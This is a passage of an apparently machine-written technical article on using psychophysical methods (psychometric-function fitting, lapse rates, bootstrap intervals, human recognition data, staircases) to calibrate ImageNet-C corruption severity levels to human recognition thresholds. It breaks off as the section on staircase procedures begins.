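# Adaptive psychophysical procedures for setting image-corruption levels at human thresholds

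## How ImageNet-C sets severity, and what a human threshold is

Corruption robustness is an image classifier's ability to name objects correctly after noise, blur, bad weather or heavy compression has damaged the picture. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, using software to damage labeled test images and then counting a model's mistakes. The benchmark's designers must decide how much to damage the images. The *corruption strength* is the value of the parameter that controls a corruption, such as the standard deviation of added noise. A *severity level* is one of the few fixed strengths at which the benchmark tests models.

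Psychophysics measures how perception depends on physical stimuli. Its methods can find the corruption strength at which people begin to notice the damage to an image, or stop recognising the object in it. Several of these methods are adaptive, meaning they choose each new stimulus based on the person's earlier responses. Benchmark makers could use the resulting strengths as severity levels, but ImageNet-C, which set the pattern for most later benchmarks, set its levels differently.

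### Fifteen corruptions at five levels

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of the 50,000 validation photographs in ImageNet, each of which has one of 1,000 labels. ImageNet-C uses 15 types of corruption: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type has five severity levels, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Every image keeps its original label. The rules discourage training on the corruptions, so that the score reflects how well a model handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

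Gaussian noise is the simplest of the fifteen. The software scales pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, adds an independent random number to each colour channel of each pixel, and clips whatever falls outside the range:

x̃ = clip(x + ε), with ε drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation c

The table below lists the settings for corruption strength, c, in yamle, a software library that adapts the benchmark's original code. These settings apply to images more than 64 pixels wide. Brightness is included for comparison.

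| Corruption | Parameter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation c | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Defocus blur | radius of the blurring disk, in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Brightness | amount added | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The noise levels form a roughly multiplicative series. Each is 1.5 times the previous one or slightly less, so the steps grow from 0.04 to 0.12. The blur radius increases by one pixel, then by two pixels at each of the next three steps, so neither the steps nor the ratios are equal. Brightness rises in equal steps. Fog has two parameters, one for thickness and one for texture. Between levels 3 and 4, the thickness stays at 2.5 and only the texture changes.

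The level numbers are not comparable between image sizes either. For images of 32 pixels or less, the code in yamle uses noise from 0.04 to 0.10, so the harshest level for small images is weaker than level 2 for large ones. This may be reasonable, because a small image has less detail to lose. The large-image series stops at 0.38, but nothing special happens at that value. *ConwayNet* (2026), a study of a network design meant to resist noise, uses the same five values and adds four more, up to 1.20.

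In the section on the benchmark's design, Hendrycks and Dietterich write only that there are five levels because "corruptions can manifest themselves at varying intensities". That is a reason to have several levels, but it doesn't explain the choice of these particular values. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), the first version of the paper, gives the same reason. An appendix to the 2019 version shows a photograph of a frog under the five levels of impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black, white or stray colours, and describes the range as "negligible to pulverizing". Neither the design section nor the appendix ties a setting to a measurement on people or to a target accuracy for a model.

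"Negligible" seems to describe how the frog looks to a person, not how the noise affected AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that the benchmark uses as its baseline. AlexNet's error rate was 43.5% on clean images and averaged 92.3% over the five levels of impulse noise. To give that average, its error rate at the mildest level must have been at least 61.5%, which is the figure if it misclassified every image at the other four levels.

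Datasets for image-quality assessment, where people rate how good a picture looks, space their severity levels differently. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out that their designers intend equal steps in severity to reflect perceptual change rather than fixed increments of a software parameter.

### What dividing by AlexNet's errors does

Hendrycks and Dietterich knew that their corruption types differ in difficulty. Fog, they observe, often obscures an object's class more than a change of brightness does. They dealt with this in the scoring. Write E(f, s, c) for the share of images that model f gets wrong under corruption type c at level s. The *corruption error* of the model is then

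CE(f, c) = [E(f, 1, c) + … + E(f, 5, c)] / [E(AlexNet, 1, c) + … + E(AlexNet, 5, c)]

and the average of the 15 corruption errors is the mean corruption error, or mCE, the headline number of the benchmark.

In the paper, AlexNet's average error is 88.6% for Gaussian noise, 81.9% for fog and 56.5% for brightness. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, has corruption errors of 80%, 66% and 57% on the same three. Multiplying these by AlexNet's errors gives ResNet-50's raw average errors, which are about 71%, 54% and 32%. The division narrows the gap between noise and brightness from 39 points to 23.

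The denominator is constant for each corruption type, so it affects how much each type counts in the mean but not which of two models does better on that type. One percentage point of average error on brightness moves the mCE about 1.6 times as far as one point on impulse noise, because AlexNet's error rate was much lower on brightness. A different baseline would give different weights, which could reverse the ranking of two models with different strengths. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore go slightly too far when they write that "any baseline will do", even one that gets every image wrong. With that baseline, the mCE becomes a plain average of error rates.

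Dividing by a baseline's error rates rescales the scores after the test but doesn't change the severity levels, and this would be true even if the baseline were human. Rescaling also can't correct a badly chosen level. If level 5 of some corruption is so harsh that nearly every model fails, it adds almost the same amount to the numerator and denominator, which only pulls the models' scores closer together.

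### Equal levels, unequal difficulty

ImageNet-C's construction does not make the same severity level equally hard across corruption types, although a reader of a results table will naturally assume that level 3 fog is about as hard as level 3 noise. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from four of the corruption types with two standard image metrics, using 500 images for each type and level. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) falls as the average squared difference between clean and damaged pixels grows. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and equals 1 for identical images. A lower value of either metric means more damage. The last column gives the accuracy of one of the paper's classifiers, which gets 70% of clean images right.

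| Corruption at level 3 | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 18.4 | 0.34 | 30% |
| Motion blur | 19.9 | 0.55 | 34% |
| Fog | 12.7 | 0.53 | 46% |
| JPEG compression | 27.4 | 0.81 | 49% |

Fog is by far the harshest of the four types by PSNR, but noise is the harshest by SSIM, and the classifier also does worst on noise. JPEG compression at level 5 is no worse than Gaussian noise at level 1 on either metric (PSNR of 24.7 against 24.5 decibels, SSIM of 0.71 against 0.58), yet the classifier's accuracy is 24% on the JPEG images and 54% on the noisy ones. Zhang and colleagues combined these four types with six of their own and used the two metrics to set the levels of the new ones. They warn that a fixed severity "does not denote equal difficulty across types".

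None of these columns measures how hard the images are for people. People may see through fog easily and struggle with noise, or the reverse, and only testing them would show which. Human difficulty matters because the case for corruption benchmarks relies on a comparison with people. Hendrycks and Dietterich open their paper by observing that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse human vision in the way they confuse classifiers. A model's score at level 3 would be easier to interpret if we knew how people do at that level.

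ImageNet-C counts an answer as wrong when it differs from the original photograph's label, which is fair only while the damaged image still shows the object. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of an image, leaves out level 5, the highest severity, because the damage "often obscures the target object, rendering classification impractical". If the object is gone, the label no longer describes the picture, and a model that answers correctly is guessing or using something other than what a person would call the object. A model may legitimately use information that people cannot see, but testing that ability is different from testing whether models keep up with human vision, and level 5 may mix the two in proportions that nobody set.

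### The psychometric function

For one corruption type and one *observer* (the person whose responses are measured), the *psychometric function* is the curve that gives the probability of a correct response at each corruption strength. To measure it, an experimenter shows the observer many corrupted photographs and asks what is in each one.

The usual task is a *forced choice*: on every trial the observer must pick one of a fixed number of answers, say sixteen categories such as dog, boat and clock, even if the picture looks like static. If observers could answer "I can't tell", cautious and bold people with the same eyesight would produce different curves. The standard formula, which *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* sets out with Greek letters for the same quantities, is

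ψ(x) = g + (1 − g − l) F(x)

Here x is the corruption strength, ψ(x) is the probability of a correct response, and F(x) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 that describes the effect of the stimulus. F has two parameters, one for its position along the x-axis and one for its steepness, so ψ has four parameters including g and l.

The *guess rate* g is the probability of being right by chance, and the floor of the curve. In a forced choice, the number of equally likely answers fixes g at 1/2 for two answers, 1/3 for three and 1/16 for sixteen. An observer who presses "dog" whenever the image is unreadable still averages 1/16, provided that each of the sixteen categories has the same number of images. Without a forced choice, g is harder to determine. In *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a study of light sensitivity at the centre of the retina,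 participants reported whether they had seen a stimulus. Here g was the rate of "seen" responses when there was nothing to see, and the researchers had to estimate it from the data, within limits of 0 and 0.05.

The *lapse rate* l is the probability of an error unrelated to stimulus strength, such as a slip of the hand. It limits the top of the curve to 1 − l, slightly below perfect performance. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* restricts the term to errors that would remain however easy the stimulus became, because a mistake on the easiest stimulus in an experiment may still be a failure of perception. Image-corruption experiments should therefore include clean photographs. If the mildest noise were 0.08, researchers could not distinguish a slip of the hand from a failure to see through that noise.

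The ceiling can also reflect ignorance. In *Deficits in the pitch sensitivity of cochlear-implanted children speaking English or Mandarin*, some listeners could not beat chance even on the largest pitch difference. The researchers therefore let l go as high as 60% and took it to indicate a listener's best possible performance. Similarly, someone who cannot tell terrier breeds apart would mislabel many clean images when using ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Broad categories largely avoid this problem.

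In most psychophysical experiments a stronger stimulus is easier (a brighter flash, a louder tone), and F rises. Corruption works the other way, so F starts at 1 for the clean image and falls towards 0. Several formulas give a suitable shape. *Spectral-temporal processing of naturalistic sounds in monkeys and humans* uses the Weibull function, which rises, and subtracting it from 1 gives a falling version:

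F(x) = exp(−(x/α)^β)

where α sets the position of the curve and β its steepness. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an observer in a sixteen-way forced choice has α = 0.40 and β = 2 for Gaussian noise, with a lapse rate of 0.02. The formula then gives these accuracies:

| Standard deviation of the noise | 0 (clean) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
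| Correct responses | 98% | 94% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% | 6% |

Accuracy slips slowly at first, drops fastest in the middle, and flattens out at the guess rate.

### From accuracy to corruption strength

A *threshold* is the corruption strength at which performance reaches a stated *criterion*, and the criterion is the level of performance, such as 75% correct, that defines it. In a naming task the result is a recognition threshold. If observers instead have to tell the damaged image from the clean one, it is a detection threshold. Mathematically a threshold is the psychometric function read backwards, and for the falling Weibull curve one can solve for it directly:

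threshold = α · [ln((1 − g − l) / (criterion − g))]^(1/β)

The invented observer has a threshold of about 0.12 at a criterion of 90%, 0.21 at 75% and 0.34 at 50%, so a threshold reported without its criterion is nearly useless. *Spectral-temporal processing of naturalistic sounds in monkeys and humans* puts the threshold halfway between the floor and the ceiling of the curve, while *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* puts it where the curve is steepest. The accuracy at the halfway point depends on the task. With a lapse rate of 0.02, it is 74% with two possible answers and 52% with sixteen. For a benchmark, it is simpler to state the accuracy directly, along with the number of answers.

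The *slope* is the rate at which accuracy changes with corruption strength around the threshold. It determines how far apart the thresholds for different criteria lie. If the same observer had a steeper curve, with β = 4, the 90% and 50% thresholds would move to 0.22 and 0.37, which is a narrower range. A designer who spaces levels by eye on such a corruption can easily go from trivial to hopeless in one step.

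ImageNet-C fixes the corruption strengths first and measures accuracy at them afterwards. With psychophysical methods, a designer can instead choose an accuracy and then find the corruption strength that produces it. If level 3 were defined as the strength at which observers name 75% of the objects correctly, it would mean the same thing for fog as for noise, however different their parameters are. Setting the accuracy for the top level well above the guess rate would also ensure that observers could still recognise the object in a known share of the images. Levels set in this way are *calibrated levels*. The designer would first have to reduce fog's two parameters to a single scale from thin to thick, since a threshold is a point on one axis. The experimenter also doesn't know a real observer's α and β beforehand, and so has to estimate them, or the threshold itself, from a limited number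 of right and wrong answers.

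## The method of constant stimuli and fitting the psychometric function

The most direct way to estimate an observer's psychometric function is to choose several corruption strengths in advance, collect answers at each one, and fit a curve to the results. This is the *method of constant stimuli*, so named because the strengths stay the same whatever the observer answers. Adaptive procedures change the strengths during the session and can require fewer trials, but they use the same curves and much of the same statistics.

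### Collecting the counts

The experimenter picks five to nine corruption strengths. One should be zero (the clean photograph), one should be strong enough to bring the observer close to guessing, and the rest should lie in the range where accuracy falls. That range isn't known exactly beforehand, so experimenters usually run a short pilot session first.

Each strength gets the same number of trials, often between 20 and 100. With sixteen categories, 80 trials is convenient because it allows five photographs per category. The software shuffles all the trials so that the observer cannot tell how noisy the next picture will be, and so that practice and tiredness affect every strength about equally. An observer should see each photograph only once, because someone who has seen the clean version may recognise the noisy version from memory.

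When the session ends, the experimenter counts the correct answers at each strength, fits a curve to the counts, and reads off the strength at which the curve crosses the criterion.

### The likelihood

Suppose an observer gives k correct answers in n trials at corruption strength x. If every trial is independent and has the same probability ψ(x) of a correct answer, then k follows a binomial distribution. Multiplying over the strengths gives the probability of the whole data set, known as the *likelihood* when one treats the data as fixed and the curve's parameters as the unknowns:

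L(α, β, l) = product over strengths of C(n, k) · ψ(x)^k · (1 − ψ(x))^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k correct answers among n trials. It doesn't depend on the parameters, so it doesn't affect which curve fits best. The forced choice fixes the guess rate g at 1/16, so g doesn't need to be estimated.

The *maximum-likelihood estimate* is the set of parameters that makes L as large as possible. If 30 of 80 answers at one strength are correct, a curve that predicts 40% accuracy there gives this count a probability of 8.3%, and a curve that predicts 50% gives it 0.7%. The first curve is therefore about eleven times as likely on this evidence. The computer compares curves at all strengths at once, usually using the logarithm of L, which turns the product into a sum.

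No formula gives the best parameters directly, so the software searches for them. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in the first of two papers called *The psychometric function*, use a search that starts from a guess and moves step by step towards higher likelihood. Such a search can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. The Palamedes Toolbox's *How a Maximum-Likelihood fit may fail* illustrates this problem for the same algorithm. Starting the search from several places is an easy precaution.

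The experimenter also has to choose the formula for F. These are the common ones, written so that they fall as corruption gets stronger:

| Curve | F(x) | Position | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | exp(−(x/α)^β) | α | β |
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + exp((x − m)/s)) | m | s (smaller is steeper) |
| Cumulative normal | 1 − Φ((x − m)/s) | m | s (smaller is steeper) |

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The three curves are hard to tell apart in the middle of their range and differ mainly in the tails. With no image corruption (x = 0), the curve should equal exactly 1, but only the Weibull curve does. For example, a logistic curve with m = 0.33 and s = 0.08 gives F(0) = 0.984, so the model would attribute some errors on noise-free pictures to noise. Replacing x with its logarithm fixes this.

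### A worked example

The counts below are invented. One observer names objects in photographs with added Gaussian noise, choosing among sixteen categories. There are 80 trials at each of seven noise strengths, 560 in all. The last row comes from the fit.

| Standard deviation of the noise | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 80 | 78 | 74 | 61 | 49 | 30 | 18 | 5 |
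| Observed accuracy | 97.5% | 92.5% | 76.3% | 61.3% | 37.5% | 22.5% | 6.3% |
| Fitted accuracy | 97.5% | 92.2% | 77.8% | 58.8% | 40.3% | 20.2% | 7.9% |

With a Weibull curve and g = 0.0625, the maximum-likelihood estimates are α = 0.4025, β = 2.017 and l = 0.025. To find the threshold at 50% correct, put these into the inverted curve:

1. (1 − g − l) / (criterion − g) = 0.9127 / 0.4375 = 2.086
2. The natural logarithm of 2.086 is 0.735.
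3. 0.735 to the power 1/2.017 is 0.859.
4. 0.859 × 0.4025 = 0.346

So this observer names half of the objects correctly when the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.35. That value lies between two of the tested strengths, so it is interpolated from the fitted curve.

The same curve yields a threshold for any other criterion between its floor and its ceiling, without further trials. That is a real attraction for a benchmark, which needs several severity levels for each corruption:

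| Criterion | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption strength | 0.119 | 0.215 | 0.346 | 0.505 |
| Standard error | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.028 |

The standard errors come from the curvature of the log-likelihood around its peak. They are small if the likelihood drops quickly as the parameters move away from their best values. The 50% threshold is uncertain by about 5% of its value and the 90% threshold by 14%, so the mildest level of a human-calibrated benchmark would be the least certain in relative terms, at least with this placement of strengths. That level also depends most on the lapse rate, because near the ceiling a small change in the ceiling's height shifts the threshold a lot.

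A benchmark designer could instead run a separate adaptive procedure for each criterion, which is often the better plan when there is only one. When there are several, the whole curve matters, and trials concentrated around one point estimate it poorly. Kuss et al. (2005) advise against fitting complete curves to such trials for that reason.

### When the strengths miss the threshold

The example works because its strengths lie on both sides of every threshold in the table. Suppose the experimenter had been cautious and used 0, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.20, again with 80 trials each. The same observer would have scored at least 78% on average at every strength. The same curvature calculation then gives a standard error of about 0.094 for the 50% threshold, instead of 0.016. Getting back to 0.016 with these strengths would take more than 30 times as many trials.

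α and β can compensate for each other. A curve that starts to fall late and then drops steeply can fit the data at mild corruption strengths about as well as one that falls early and gently, yet the two cross 50% at very different strengths. The data don't rule out either curve, and the threshold estimate depends on the assumption that the Weibull formula holds at strengths nobody has tested.

If all the corruption strengths tested are too harsh, they measure the lower half of the curve well but not the point where accuracy starts to fall, so the mild levels have to be extrapolated. Clean photographs help by fixing the curve's ceiling, but they don't show where the fall begins.

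Spreading the strengths widely only partly solves the problem. In the example, the observer can do little but guess on the trials at 0.80, so these trials add little to the estimate of any threshold above 25%. The experimenter includes them in case an observer sees through noise unusually well.

### How one slip can bend the curve

Experimenters used to routinely set the lapse rate to zero. Attentive observers rarely lapse, but maximum-likelihood fitting is very sensitive to the few lapses that do occur. If the curve predicts 99.99% accuracy at some stimulus strength, a single error there has a probability of only 0.01%, and maximizing the likelihood distorts the rest of the curve to raise that probability.

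Wichmann and Hill show how one lapse can distort a fit, using a made-up observer in a two-choice detection task where stronger stimuli are easier to detect. The observer completes 50 trials at each of six stimulus strengths. Before the last trial, which is at the highest strength, the observer has made no errors at that strength, and the best-fitting Weibull curve has α = 1.57 and β = 4.36. On the last trial, the observer blinks and guesses wrong. With the lapse rate fixed at zero, the new fit has α = 2.60 and β = 2.19. The slope at the threshold falls by nearly half, and the threshold, at about 75% correct, rises from 1.45 to 2.20. If the lapse rate is free to vary, the same error has little effect, because a fitted lapse rate of 0.014 accounts for it and the slope stays almost unchanged.

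In that example, the error occurs at an unusually strong stimulus. To study more ordinary experiments, Wichmann and Hill simulated 672,000 data sets, with seven ways of placing six stimulus strengths, true lapse rates from 0 to 0.05, and between 120 and 960 trials per data set. They fitted each data set either with the lapse rate fixed at zero or with it free to vary from 0 to 0.06.

Fixing the lapse rate at zero made slope estimates up to 30% too shallow. The bias was largest for stimulus placements that included a point near perfect performance. Adding trials left the bias about the same size but narrowed the 95% interval, so with 960 trials the true value often lay outside it. Letting the lapse rate vary gave essentially unbiased estimates with 480 or more trials, but 120 trials were too few for some placements under either method.

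Wichmann and Hill found that fixing the lapse rate at a small positive number works if the true rate is within about 0.01 of that number. Experimenters cannot count on this, since even a single observer's estimates ranged from 0 to 0.05. In the data of Read et al. (2010), however, any value between 0.0005 and 0.05 gave very similar thresholds. The two results need not conflict, because how much the choice matters depends on where the trials lie and on whether the experimenter also wants the slope, which a benchmark with several levels requires.

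In *The psychometric function: The lapse rate revisited* (2012), Prins could not reproduce the finding that a free lapse rate makes the estimates essentially unbiased. The simulations produced systematic biases in both thresholds and slopes. The documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting psychometric functions, gives part of the explanation. When few or no trials lie where the curve has nearly reached its ceiling, the data contain almost no information about the lapse rate, so a fit that leaves it free can compensate for a higher lapse rate by changing the slope or threshold.

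Prins's objection is a sound warning about where to place stimuli, and it is unusually easy to follow with image corruption because accuracy on clean photographs measures the ceiling directly. Including clean photographs also makes it untenable to assume a lapse rate of zero.

In the worked example, a curve with l = 0 predicts 100% accuracy on clean photographs. The observer made two errors on them, which have zero probability under this curve for any α and β, so no fit exists. If the experimenter drops the clean photographs and fixes l at zero, the fit gives β = 1.89 instead of 2.02, and the thresholds move only slightly, from 0.346 to 0.341 at 50% correct and from 0.119 to 0.124 at 90%. They move so little because even the mildest remaining noise causes some genuine errors. If the set had included a strength of 0.02, two slips there could have distorted the fit far more.

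The estimated lapse rate is unreliable, as Wichmann and Hill point out, because a data set contains so few lapses. In the example, the estimate is 0.025 with a standard error of 0.017. This imprecision matters little, since the purpose of estimating the lapse rate is to keep errors of attention from distorting the threshold.

### Intervals from resampling and from Bayes' rule

The standard errors in the example rely on an approximation that becomes exact only with very large data sets. In the second of their two papers, Wichmann and Hill (2001) advise against such approximations for typical experiments, which have 4 to 10 strengths and 20 to 100 trials at each. They recommend the *bootstrap*, which replaces the approximation with simulation:

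1. Take the fitted curve as if it were the truth.
2. Simulate a new experiment from it, with the same strengths and the same numbers of trials.
3. Fit a curve to the simulated counts and record its threshold.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded thresholds is a simple 95% confidence interval.

This bootstrap is parametric. A nonparametric bootstrap would instead resample the observed answers at each strength, treating the observed accuracy of 61.3% at 0.30 as the true accuracy even though the fitted curve gives 58.8%. Wichmann and Hill prefer the parametric version because anyone who fits a curve has already accepted its assumptions. They also recommend correcting the interval computed from the simulated thresholds for bias and for uncertainty that changes with the parameter values.

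The bootstrap simulates data from the fitted curve, so if that curve is far from the true one, the simulations describe the wrong observer. As a check, Wichmann and Hill repeat the simulation from eight other pairs of α and β around the best fit and keep the widest of the nine intervals. This usually also exposes a badly placed set of strengths, because the interval width then changes a lot from one pair to the next.

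Bayesian fitting starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each parameter value is before the experiment. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the *posterior*, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards. Wichmann and Hill's limit of 0.06 on the lapse rate is a simple prior, with equal weight inside the limit and none outside. Other priors taper gradually. One of the Palamedes Toolbox's demonstration programs has used a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, for the lapse rate since 2023, according to the toolbox's *What's new?*.

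A full Bayesian analysis keeps the whole posterior, not just its peak. Its 95% interval contains the threshold with a probability of 95%, given the model and the prior, whereas a confidence level describes how often the method's intervals would contain the threshold over repeated experiments. The posterior also helps in setting several levels at once. Each draw from it is a complete curve that gives a full set of levels, so the designer can see how errors in the 90% and 50% levels are correlated. However, the prior can dominate when data are scarce. Treutwein and Strasburger (1999), in *Fitting the psychometric function*, note the related problem that fixing parameters at default values may introduce an unknown bias into the parameter of interest.

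### Checking the fit, and counts that vary too much

An interval means little if the curve has the wrong shape. The usual measure of misfit is the *deviance*, which compares the fitted curve with a model that reproduces every observed proportion exactly. Writing y for the observed proportion correct at a strength,

D = 2 · sum over strengths of n · [y · ln(y/ψ) + (1 − y) · ln((1 − y)/(1 − ψ))]

A perfect fit has a deviance, D, of 0. The worked example has seven strengths and three fitted parameters, so if the model is right, D should be roughly 7 − 3 = 4. The actual value is about 1.2, so the counts give no reason to doubt the curve.

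The textbook test compares the deviance with a chi-squared distribution, but it can be very inaccurate when blocks have few trials. In one of Wichmann and Hill's simulations, with six stimulus strengths and 50 trials at each, the test failed to reject 60% of the data sets it should have rejected. In another, with 240 strengths and only two trials at each, it rejected 90% of the data sets it should have accepted. They recommend simulating about 10,000 data sets from the fitted curve instead and checking where the observed deviance falls among the simulated deviances.

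A fitted curve can have a good overall deviance and still differ systematically from the data. Wichmann and Hill give the example of a visual masking experiment, in which one pattern makes another harder to see, with 50 trials at each of ten stimulus strengths. The deviance was unremarkable, but the gaps between the data and the curve changed systematically with the predicted accuracy, enough to reject the Weibull curve. Plotting the same gaps in the order of testing can reveal learning.

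Too large a deviance may mean that the formula for F is wrong or that there is *overdispersion*, where the counts vary more than they would under a binomial distribution. This can happen when attention drifts during the session or one answer influences the next. Such influences are well established, yet Fründ et al. (2014) found that only 1 of 54 relevant articles in the 2011 volumes of two journals had checked and corrected for them. If the analyst ignores overdispersion, the threshold may still be about right, but its interval will be too narrow.

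Schütt et al. (2016) handle this with a *beta-binomial* model. Instead of a single probability ψ(x) at each strength, the model assumes that the probability itself varies from block to block, following a beta distribution with mean ψ(x). A fifth parameter, η, sets the amount of variation. The variance of the observed proportion becomes

ψ(1 − ψ)/n · [1 + (n − 1)η²]

With η = 0 this is the ordinary binomial variance. With η = 0.1 and 80 trials, the bracket equals 1.79, so standard errors grow by about a third, and the 50% threshold in the example would have a standard error of 0.022 instead of 0.016. As n grows, the variance approaches η²ψ(1 − ψ) rather than zero, so beyond some point adding blocks is better than lengthening them. Seven counts constrain η only weakly, which is one reason to estimate it with a prior.

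Photographs differ greatly in difficulty. This causes overdispersion when several people see the same photographs at the same corruption strength, because a hard photograph then produces several errors together. Adding up people's counts is therefore not enough when pooling their data. If the software instead draws a fresh photograph at random for every trial, the differences in difficulty average out within the binomial model.

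### Two large human data sets

In 2018, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues used the method of constant stimuli to test how well people recognise degraded photographs. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* reports 82,880 trials across twelve kinds of degradation. Each experiment had five or six participants, except the colour experiment, which had three. A photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a 200-millisecond noise pattern meant to cut short further processing in the brain. The observer then clicked on one of sixteen categories, such as bear, bottle or truck.

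Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, collected new answers for the same twelve degradations and added five sets of images without graded strengths, such as sketches and silhouettes. The total, including three sets from earlier work, was 85,120 trials from 90 observers. The main design change from 2018 was that all observers in an experiment saw the same images, so the researchers could compare people and models image by image. The model scores in both papers are now out of date. The three networks tested in 2018 did worse than people on most degradations, but by 2021 the best models matched or beat people on most of the image sets.

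Eight of the twelve degradations can yield a threshold. Three of the other four have only two conditions, such as colour and greyscale. The fourth is rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which is not a scale from mild to severe. The eight graded degradations account for 40,320 of the 85,120 trials in the 2021 collection. In the table, an eidolon is an image whose local structure the software has scrambled, and "reach" controls how far.

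| Degradation | Number of strengths | Human accuracy in 2018 | Strengths with human accuracy below 20% in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise (width) | 8 | 45.6% at 0.35 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| Reduced contrast | 8 | 47.6% at 5% | 3%, 1% |
| Low-pass filter, or blur (standard deviation) | 8 | 48.5% at 7 | 15, 40 |
| High-pass filter (standard deviation) | 8 | 49.8% at 0.7 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.4 |
| Phase noise (width) | 7 | 57.4% at 90° | 150°, 180° |
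| Eidolon I, II and III (reach) | 8 each | not listed | from 64, 32 and 16 upwards |

In the first four rows, one tested strength lies almost exactly at the 50% threshold. For phase noise, the threshold must be somewhat above 90°, and the next tested strength is 120°. If the trials were evenly divided, each observer in the 2021 experiments completed 160 trials per strength. The standard error for an accuracy near 50% is then about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to estimate a usable 50% threshold for each person.

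Thresholds at lower criteria are harder to estimate. For uniform noise, accuracy falls from nearly 50% at a strength of 0.35 to below 20% at 0.6, with no strength tested in between. A 30% threshold would fall somewhere in that gap, and its estimated position would depend on the formula for F. Contrast and the high-pass filter have the same problem. For Eidolon III, people score 20% or more at only three distorted strengths, and the reach doubles from each to the next. Accuracy is below 20% in 20 of the 63 graded conditions, so nearly a third of the graded trials went to images that people could barely recognise. These strengths suited the researchers' aim of comparing people with models over the full range, but they are mostly of little use for finding thresholds.

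At the mild end, the limit is how well people recognise undamaged images. In the 2018 data, they correctly named only 88.5% of the undamaged colour photographs and 86.6% of the greyscale ones, so the average observer has no 90% threshold in that task. The usual upper limit of 0.06 on the lapse rate would also be too low, because errors on clean images are about twice as common. Most of these errors are probably failures to recognise a difficult picture in 200 milliseconds rather than slips of the hand, but the fitted ceiling still has to allow for them. The data can't be used to estimate detection thresholds, because nobody asked the observers whether an image looked damaged.

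A designer also cannot copy the noise threshold into ImageNet-C, because Geirhos and colleagues converted the photographs to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. The same noise would hide less in a full-contrast picture. The data also contain no fog, snow or JPEG compression.

### Noise thresholds by spatial frequency

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured noise thresholds for natural photographs more directly, to find out which spatial frequencies (how coarse or fine the detail is) people use to recognise objects. If weak noise of a certain fineness ruins recognition, people must rely on detail of that fineness.

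They reduced greyscale photographs to 20% contrast and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16. A filter confined the noise to one of seven frequency bands, from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image, each centred at twice the frequency of the one before. Fourteen people recruited online each completed 1,100 trials, including 50 for practice, sorting the images into sixteen categories with unlimited viewing time. Each person saw about 31 images for each combination of noise strength and band. They then found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50% in each band.

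They describe no psychometric fit for this step. They assigned the thresholds to the tested strengths, with one further category for thresholds above 0.16, then fitted a bell-shaped curve across the seven bands. The curve for the averaged human data peaks at about 40 cycles per image and is one octave wide, so its upper edge is at twice the frequency of its lower edge. The 76 neural networks in the study, all from 2023 or earlier, had curves at least twice as wide.

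These thresholds are a coarse source of severity levels. Neighbouring strengths differ by a factor of two, so a reported threshold of 0.08 could represent a fairly wide range of true values. The parameters of the fitted curve also imply thresholds near 0.08 in only two bands, centred on 28 and 56 cycles per image, and above 0.16 in the other five, where every tested strength was apparently below the threshold. The measurements were enough to show which frequencies matter most, but a designer who wanted the 50% level in each band would have to test stronger noise and fit a curve to the counts.

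## Staircase procedures

A *staircase* raises or lowers the corruption strength according to the observer's answers, so it spends fewer trials far from the threshold than the method of constant stimuli does. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable share of perception researchers and clinicians still rely on standard staircases, although more sophisticated methods exist.

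### The simplest rule

After a correct answer, the software makes the next picture one step noisier, and after an error, it makes the next picture one step cleaner. The noise level therefore tends to rise when it is low, because most answers are correct, and to fall when it is high, because most are wrong. It ends up moving back and forth around the 50% threshold, where correct answers and errors are equally likely. Each change of direction is called a *reversal*.

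Psychophysicists call this the one-up, one-down rule. "Up" usually means a stronger signal, which makes the trial easier, but stronger corruption makes it harder. To avoid confusion, this section uses *hardening step* for an increase in corruption strength and *easing step* for a decrease.

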